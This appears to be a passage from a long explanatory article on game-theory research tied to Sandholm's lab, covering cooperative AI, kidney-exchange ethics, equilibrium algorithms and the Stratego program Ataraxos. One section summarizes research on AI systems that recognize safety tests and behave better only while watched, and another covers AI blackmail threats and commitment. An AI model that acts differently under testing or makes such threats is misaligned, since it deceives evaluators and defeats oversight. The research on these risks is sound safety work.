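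In 2020, Larson wrote *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* with Allan Dafoe, Edward Hughes and five others, most of them at DeepMind. They argued that AI researchers had concentrated on games of pure conflict, such as Go and two-player poker, although most real situations let everyone gain from cooperating. They grouped the abilities that cooperation requires into understanding others, communicating, making commitments and building institutions. Commitment and institutions were familiar subjects in Sandholm's laboratory, though with eight authors it is hard to know how much of the framework came from Larson.

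Two years later, Conitzer left Duke University to direct the new Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) at Carnegie Mellon. The lab started with $3 million from the Center for Emerging Risk Research in Switzerland and $500,000 from the Cooperative AI Foundation, according to the university's *Expert in Ethics and AI Joins CMU Faculty This Fall*.

Conitzer explained the lab's concerns in a 2023 talk, *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, using the example of two Amazon sellers who priced the same book with simple programs. One program set its price at about 0.99 times the competitor's, and the other at about 1.27 times. Each round of updates therefore raised both prices by about 26%, and they reached $24 million before someone intervened. The damage was small, but he worried about similar interactions in electrical grids or warfare.

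He also argued that aligning each AI system separately "is not enough", since even systems with nearly the right goals can produce a terrible result together. The traveler's dilemma, a standard puzzle, shows how. Two programs each name a whole number from 2 to 100, and their owners want the lower of the two numbers to be as high as possible. Each program's score is that lower number, plus 2 if it named the lower number or minus 2 if it named the higher. If both name 100, either can gain by switching to 99, which scores 101. The other then gains by switching to 98, and so on. The only equilibrium is for both to name 2, even though each program's score is always within 2 points of the number its owner wants to maximize.

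### Programs that read or run each other

People find it hard to prove what they will do, but others can read a program's code. Moshe Tennenholtz built on this difference in 2004 when he defined program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program that takes the other player's code as input before choosing an action.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Defecting gives a player more whatever the other does, so ordinary players both defect and get 1 each. Now suppose each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. Anyone who submits a different program gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch, and both get 3.

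Conitzer called this idea "probably very brittle", because two programs that behave identically will fail to cooperate if one of them contains an extra space. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher in his lab, had proposed a more robust version. This program cooperates outright, say, 5% of the time, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its response. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends after 20 programs on average and both cooperate. An opponent that always defects gets only 1.15 on average. In 2025, Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer extended the approach to more players and a wider range of outcomes.

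Today's AI systems do not fit these models well. Reading the billions of numbers inside a language model does not reveal what it will do, and companies often keep those numbers secret. Running a copy of the model requires less understanding but still requires access to it. In a 2023 paper, Oesterheld, Conitzer and others gave agents only a single number measuring how similar they were to each other, and found that simple learning programs could learn to cooperate on that basis.

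### Safe Pareto improvements and threats

Cooperation can also fail because the players disagree about what would happen without a deal. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each hopes the other will swerve. If both expect to win, neither will accept a compromise.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021), Oesterheld and Conitzer considered people who send representatives to play a game for them and can jointly change the representatives' instructions. They looked for agreements that leave everyone at least as well off as in the original game, however that game would have gone.

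*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on the game of Chicken. This version adds a move in which the second player concedes. Conceding gives the first player 8 and the second player 0, so the second player would never choose it alone.

The players agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on pieces of paper and reveal them together. What they wrote determines what they actually do and who pays whom. For example, if only the first player wrote "dare", the second concedes and the first pays the second 3, which leaves the first with 5 and the second with 3.

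| What the players choose | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This preserves the players' preferences and the relative sizes of their gains and losses, so they should choose between "dare" and "swerve" as they would have before. Neither player does worse in any row, and they never have to agree on who would have won. But the method assumes that people play the two games the same way, and it needs binding promises. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), Sauerberg and Oesterheld studied promises that others can check by watching what the players do, such as a promise not to use a certain action.

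One objection to this research is that commitment can help AI systems make threats as well as cooperate, since a program that can prove it will keep a promise can also prove it will carry out a blackmail threat. Two AI systems might also each commit to demanding 60% of something before learning that the other has done the same, and both demands could not be met.

Oesterheld's answer began with surrogate goals, an idea he proposed in 2016 while working at the Center on Long-Term Risk, according to the center's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. An AI agent could adopt an extra goal that its owner does not care about, such as preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere of a certain size. If the agent responds to threats against this goal exactly as it would to threats against things its owner does care about, a blackmailer might as well threaten to make the sphere. Carrying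 out that threat would do no real harm. This doesn't stop blackmail, and it fails if the blackmailer doubts that the agent cares about spheres. Safe Pareto improvements have a similar limit. If two parties each demand 60%, a safe Pareto improvement can make the resulting clash less harmful, but it doesn't change what they demand.

### Safety tests and unhelpful help

Game theory also shaped Conitzer's work on AI safety. He co-authored *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025). The paper begins by discussing the assumption behind every safety test, that a system will behave in use as it did when tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars broke this assumption because their software detected emissions tests and temporarily ran the engine more cleanly. The researchers expect advanced AI systems to become capable of similar behaviour on their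 own, whether or not they have anything like human intentions.

Kovařík and colleagues treat testing as a game between an evaluator and an AI system that may have bad goals. If the system can always recognize a test, good results reveal almost nothing about how it will behave later. If it never can, testing may catch it, and the risk of being caught also limits how often it misbehaves. If it can sometimes recognize a test, adding more tests does not always help. They describe their models as simplified illustrations and acknowledge the concern that better tests could create false confidence if very capable systems eventually learn to recognize all of them.

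The game from 2006 reappears in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026), which Conitzer and Sandholm co-wrote. A defender can guess a hidden fact or decline to guess, and a wrong guess loses 10. The other payoffs match the table above, where guessing correctly is Up, declining is Down, and the attacker is the follower. Without help, the defender declines, the attacker plays Right, and the defender gets 3. If an AI privately tells the defender the answer, guessing becomes worthwhile. The attacker foresees this and plays Left, so the defender gets only 2. Not knowing the answer had the same effect as committing to Down. The AI could restore the better result by committing to stay silent.

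The paper's main theorem concerns an AI that cannot tell defenders from attackers. For example, someone who asks how a coworker might try to upset them could be preparing for it or planning to use the same tactics on someone else. Mattsson and colleagues prove that if such an AI gives every defender all the help they need, any attacker can get full help too. They assume that one side's gain is the other's loss, and that the attacker can compute at least as well as the defender. In practice, a company can vet its users or accept that its AI will give less helpful answers.

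The *Conitzer, Vincent* page on ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, lists nine of his papers from 2025 and 2026. Sandholm co-wrote four of them, most of which are about computing or learning equilibria.

### Kidneys and public opinion

Conitzer was working on ethics well before FOCAL. Kumar reported in *AI Researcher Vincent Conitzer* (2016) that the Future of Life Institute had recommended a $200,000 grant for Conitzer's project on building ethics into AI. He is also part-time Head of Technical AI Engagement at the University of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI.

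Kidney exchange gave Conitzer a practical problem in AI ethics. The algorithms from Sandholm's group search for the best combination of transplants, but several combinations may allow the same number of transplants, so someone has to decide which patients get a kidney. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2018), Rachel Freedman, Jana Schaich Borg, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, John Dickerson and Conitzer proposed using the public's judgments to make that decision.

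They first asked people which facts about patients should count. They then described eight imaginary patients who differed in age (30 or 70), drinking before diagnosis (one alcoholic drink a month or five a day), and other health (otherwise healthy or with skin cancer in remission). The eight patients form 28 possible pairs, and for each pair they saw, participants chose who should get the only available kidney.

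The researchers used the answers to give each type of patient a weight. In their model, people would choose a patient with a weight of 3 over one with a weight of 1 in three-quarters of comparisons. People generally favored patients who were younger, drank less and had no other serious illness. The adapted algorithm still arranged as many transplants as possible and used the weights only to break ties. In simulations, this changed which patients got kidneys, but the exact weights mattered little as long as the ranking of patient types stayed the same.

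These judgments have limited effect because they are used only to break ties, but a heavy drinker could still miss out on a kidney because of them. The survey also cannot show whether a response reflects a considered moral view or a prejudice against drinkers. The summary of Conitzer's project on building ethics into AI had warned that human moral judgments "often suffer from serious flaws".

Later studies looked more closely at how people decide. Duncan McElfresh, Conitzer and colleagues (2021) modeled people who cannot choose between two patients, since forcing them to answer may record a preference they do not have. Cyrus Cousins, Vijay Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues continued this work in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026. People often use simple rules, such as ignoring small differences in age.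 The models in this paper learn a rule for each fact about a patient and combine the results. On kidney decisions, they predicted people's choices at least as well as earlier models, and their rules were easier to inspect.

### Whose judgments should guide AI?

Developers of language models face a larger version of the kidney problem. They train models on people's ratings of answers, and the raters disagree. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argued that developers should draw on social choice, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Developers already decide whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine the answers, often without treating these as political questions.

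Majority preferences can form a cycle even when every rater is consistent. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three raters then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If a developer gives each answer a single score, the scores cannot agree with all three majorities.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Similar limits apply to AI training. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) cites a result by Qiu that no method can meet natural conditions of fairness and independence together when a system must learn people's preferences under realistic constraints. Such results mean that developers must choose which conditions to give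 up, though they do not show that all methods are equally bad. In *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2026), Ratip Emin Berker, Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing the method whose ranking would change least if the data were collected again, which makes the result more stable but not necessarily fairer.

Another difficulty is that a vote counts a mild preference and a desperate need equally, but there is no agreed way to compare how strongly different people feel. Even a perfect method of combining people's views would only reflect what they think, so if most of them are wrong about how much a patient's drinking should matter, the result will be wrong too.

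## How have Christian Kroer and Gabriele Farina continued equilibrium computation?

By the time Christian Kroer and Gabriele Farina finished their doctorates, CFR was the usual way to solve large games with hidden information. Much of their work with Sandholm made these games faster to solve.

### Speeding up CFR

Brown's thesis slides show how slow the calculation can be. A player has three actions, with payoffs of 0, 1 and −1,000,000. In the first round, the program picks each action with probability one third, so its average payoff is −333,333. The first action would have done 333,333 better than this average, the second 333,334 better and the third 666,667 worse.

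CFR+, a variant Oskari Tammelin published in 2014, resets negative regrets to zero after every round. It drops the disastrous action immediately, but the other two have almost equal regrets, so it chooses each about half the time. The first action's regret then falls each round by the probability of choosing the second action, which starts at a half and rises slowly towards one. CFR+ therefore takes 471,407 rounds to bring that regret down from 333,333 points to zero and settle on the best action.

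Linear CFR multiplies each round's regrets by the round number, so round 500 counts 500 times as much as round 1. It settles on the best action in 970 rounds. The weights of those rounds add up to about 471,000, so together they have the same effect as 471,000 equally weighted rounds.

Brown and Sandholm combined linear weights with the reset to zero, but despite a theoretical guarantee, the combination performed very poorly in practice. Their discounted CFR instead shrinks old regrets gradually. With the settings Brown preferred, it keeps about 97% of each positive regret total and half of each negative one at round 10. It consistently outperformed CFR+.

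Farina, Kroer and Sandholm introduced predictive CFR+ in a paper for the 2021 AAAI conference. Before choosing a strategy, the program adds a prediction of the next round's regrets to its totals. The simplest prediction is that they will equal the last round's. In the earlier example, totals of 50 for calling and 150 for raising led the program to call 25% of the time. If the last round added 40 to the total for calling and subtracted 20 from the total for raising, the predictive version uses totals of 90 and 130, so it calls 41% of the time. It then discards the prediction and records the actual regrets, so prediction errors do not build up.

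In most of the 18 games tested, predictive CFR+ was much faster than the earlier variants, sometimes by a factor of 100 or more. Discounted CFR still did better in some of the poker games.

### Smoothing functions for game trees

Kroer also worked on the gradient-based methods that Gilpin, Sandholm and their colleagues had begun developing in 2007. These methods have trouble when the best reply jumps from one action to another. If calling is worth 1.0 and raising 0.9, the best reply is to call every time, but if a slight change in the opponent's strategy makes raising worth 1.1, the best reply becomes to raise every time.

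A smoothing function removes the jump by adding a small reward for mixing actions. If the function is entropy, a common choice, with a weight of 0.1, the best reply is to call 73% of the time in the first case and 27% in the second. In a game with many moves, each decision point needs its own reward, with a weight that reflects how much of the game follows from it. Kroer, Sandholm and others found weights that gave better guarantees of speed.

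In theory, these methods converge much faster than CFR. To make the error ten times smaller, they need about ten times as many rounds, while CFR needs a hundred times as many under its basic guarantee. In practice, though, CFR variants run much faster than their guarantees imply. In 2018, Kroer, Farina and Sandholm tested a gradient-based method on endgames from the matches of Libratus, which had used CFR, and found the method competitive with CFR and its variants.

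### Pacing in advertising auctions

Kroer's work on advertising belongs to the laboratory's research on market design. Websites auction the space for each advertisement separately, so an advertiser with a daily budget could run out of money by mid-morning. To prevent this, a platform can multiply all the advertiser's bids by a number between 0 and 1, called a pacing multiplier.

Suppose a site sells 100 views of an advertisement, and winning bidders pay what they bid. A shoe company values each view at $2 and has $100 to spend. A bank values each at $1.20 and has plenty of money. If the shoe company bids its full $2, it can afford only 50 views. With a multiplier of 0.6, it bids $1.20 and ties with the bank. It can then buy 83 views for its $100, and the bank buys the other 17.

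One advertiser's multiplier changes the prices that others face, which changes the multipliers they need. Kroer, Conitzer and the Facebook researchers Eric Sodomka and Nicolás Stier-Moses defined a pacing equilibrium as a set of multipliers under which no advertiser overspends and the platform lowers an advertiser's bids only if their budget would otherwise run out. They proved that such an equilibrium always exists in second-price auctions, but there may be several, and finding the one with the highest revenue is computationally hard. Kroer, Conitzer and others showed that first-price auctions, as in the example, are easier because the multipliers are unique and a standard optimization method can find them.

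Several companies already used pacing multipliers when this research began, so it mostly explained an existing practice. In simulations based on a real advertising market, the researchers found that multipliers calculated in advance improved the results of an algorithm that adjusts bids as the auctions happen.

### Correlated equilibrium

CFR's guarantees apply to two-player zero-sum games. Farina has worked extensively on games with more players or with shared interests, where computing a Nash equilibrium is hard. In the 1970s, Robert Aumann introduced an alternative called correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player and no player can gain by departing from the recommendations.

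The game of Chicken shows the benefit. With the original payoffs in the earlier table, a mediator can toss a coin and tell one driver to dare (for 5 points) and the other to swerve (for 1). Each does best by obeying, and each averages 3 points. Without a mediator, in the only Nash equilibrium that treats the drivers alike, each swerves five-sixths of the time. They crash in one game out of 36 on average and get about 2.67 points each.

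Players can also approach a correlated equilibrium without a mediator, by learning from repeated play. They have to minimize swap regret, which measures how much better a player would have done under the best rule for replacing one strategy with another, such as "whenever I planned to dare, swerve instead". In one-shot games, low swap regret also protects a player from manipulation, because over time an opponent can gain no more than by committing to a strategy in advance, which Conitzer and Sandholm had studied in 2006.

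Computers can quickly find a correlated equilibrium in a game with few strategies. Games with many moves are harder because a strategy specifies what to do in every situation that might arise. Twenty yes-or-no decisions allow more than a million strategies, and there are far more rules for replacing one strategy with another.

Researchers therefore limit the replacement rules that players consider. In a Φ-equilibrium, no player can gain by using any rule in the allowed set, Φ (phi). Ordinary regret, which CFR minimizes, allows only rules that always switch to one fixed strategy. *Expected Variational Inequalities* (2025) lists Farina's earlier work among the efficient methods for two larger sets of rules, including all linear ones.

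### What computers can and cannot find efficiently

Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues, including Farina, Conitzer and Sandholm, went further in *Learning and Computation of Φ-Equilibria at the Frontier of Tractability* (2025). They proved that computers can efficiently find equilibria for any set of rules with a manageable number of adjustable coefficients, including many that are not linear.

Earlier methods had to find a strategy that a replacement rule leaves unchanged, which is hard for nonlinear rules. Zhang and colleagues needed only a mixture of strategies that the rule leaves unchanged on average. They can get one by applying the rule repeatedly and giving equal weight to each strategy along the way. Because the rule turns each strategy into the next, the changes add up to the difference between the first strategy and the last. After 1,000 steps, the average change is at most a thousandth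 of the greatest distance between any two strategies. The paper also gives a method that reaches very high precision much faster.

Zhang and colleagues showed, however, that a learner facing a hostile opponent needs more rounds as the number of coefficients grows. Learning therefore becomes impractical if the set of rules is too large.

*On the Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (November 2026), by Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, again including Farina, Sandholm and Zhang, addressed the case where players consider every possible rule. The paper studied games in which each player's options form a region with flat sides, such as all the ways of dividing traffic among several roads. Finding an approximate correlated equilibrium in these games is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a problem with no known fast method. Part of the result depends on a conjecture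 for which OpenAI recently announced a proof.

The table covers games with a sequence of moves, such as poker with several players. "Efficient" means the amount of computation does not grow exponentially with the size of the game.

| Rules that players consider | Computing an equilibrium | Learning against any opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Always switch to one fixed strategy | Efficient | Efficient |
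| Linear rules | Efficient | Efficient |
| Rules with a manageable number of coefficients | Efficient | Efficient |
| Every possible rule | Unknown | Not efficient |

The last entry holds even for a learner with unlimited computing power, because the obstacle is the number of rounds. A method that does not rely on learning might still find full correlated equilibria efficiently.

### Magnetic mirror descent

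Many games have too many decision points to store a strategy for each one, so researchers train neural networks to choose moves. Self-play can then cycle through strategies without settling. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a program can move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock as it learns to beat its previous strategy. CFR's guarantee applies only to the average strategy over all rounds, and averaging thousands of versions of a neural network is awkward.

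Magnetic mirror descent, which Samuel Sokota, Brown, Kroer and others published at a 2023 conference, is a way to make the latest strategy settle down by itself. Each update favors actions that are doing well, but penalizes moving too far from the current strategy or from a fixed reference strategy, the "magnet". In rock-paper-scissors, the magnet might choose each move a third of the time. Its pull dampens the cycle, much as a penalty kept Cicero's planning close to human play. In most games, the magnet also pulls the result slightly away from equilibrium, so the program can weaken the pull as training continues.

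### Ataraxos

In September 2026, *Nature* published a paper on Ataraxos, a program for the board game Stratego. Farina was the senior author, and Sokota, of Carnegie Mellon, was the lead author. In Stratego, each player arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. Players cannot see what an opposing piece is until it battles one of their own.

A poker program can keep a probability for each of the 1,326 possible starting hands and update them after each action. For example, suppose a player holds one card and is known to fold a 3 and bet with any other rank. When that player bets, the program sets the probability of a 3 to zero and raises the probability of each of the other 12 ranks from 1/13 to 1/12. Stratego has far too many possibilities for this. A player's 40 pieces can be arranged in about 10^33 ways, according to chrisg777's notes (2025) on a lecture by Sokota, *Superhuman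 AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*. Farina said that methods developed for games like poker "definitely could not scale in this setting" (Zewe, 2026, *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*).

Ataraxos learned from 163 million games against itself, according to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026). Training made moves that led to wins more likely and moves that led to losses less likely. To keep the strategy from cycling, the team allowed large changes early in training and only small ones later. Sokota worked on both Ataraxos and magnetic mirror descent, which also restrains each update, but this similarity alone does not establish that Ataraxos uses that method.

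A second neural network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces from how they have moved. Before each move, Ataraxos draws plausible arrangements from this network, plays out its options in each and compares the results. DeepNash, a Stratego program that DeepMind introduced in 2022, did not search during play.

Ataraxos was also much cheaper to train than DeepNash. It used 16 graphics processors for a week and four more for four days. DeepNash used 1,024 specialized chips for two to three months, which the Ataraxos team estimated would cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices. Much of the saving came from a fast simulator, but Ataraxos also played only about 1/34 as many games.

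The team tested Ataraxos against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. It won 15 games, drew four and lost one. Its strategy stayed fixed, so Niemeijer could look for weaknesses without worrying that it would adapt. Another former champion considered this a large handicap, according to AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against players who challenged it, InternetUA reported in *ШІ Ataraxos переміг багаторазового чемпіона світу зі Stratego* (2026). The same design worked in other games, including the cooperative card game Hanabi.

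Ars Technica objected that negotiations and wars lack the fixed rules and clear winners of board games. The team replied that work on any real problem starts with a simplified model of it, according to MIT News' summary, *With most information hidden, the game Stratego had stumped AI*. This answers only part of the objection, because a strong strategy for a poor model may still be a bad one.

### Do games need specialized algorithms?

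Sokota, Farina and others found that policy gradient methods can outperform algorithms based on game theory when training neural networks for two-player zero-sum games, as Nadis reported in *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* (2026). Policy gradient methods, which date from the 1990s, adjust a strategy in small steps towards whatever has been working. Researchers did not design them for games with hidden information, and many assumed that the game-theoretic algorithms would do better. Sokota thought that people had missed how well policy gradient methods perform partly because the field lacked the software to compare methods rigorously.

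Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) soon reported a similar result in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. They used a plain policy gradient method to train a program for Generals.io, a strategy game with a partly hidden map. After a week of training on four graphics processors, the program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

These results fit Brown's preference for general methods over hand-designed ones. However, they concern training neural networks and do not show that CFR is a poor choice for games small enough to solve directly, such as the end of a poker hand.

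Sandholm's own recent work has focused on search. With Brian Zhang, he developed Obscuro, the first superhuman program for fog-of-war chess, in which players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. Poker programs usually start a search from every situation that the players' shared knowledge allows. In fog-of-war chess, the players share so little knowledge that this would include a vast number of positions. *General Search Techniques Without Common Knowledge for Imperfect-Information Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) presents ways to search without listing them all, and Obscuro beat the world's best human player.
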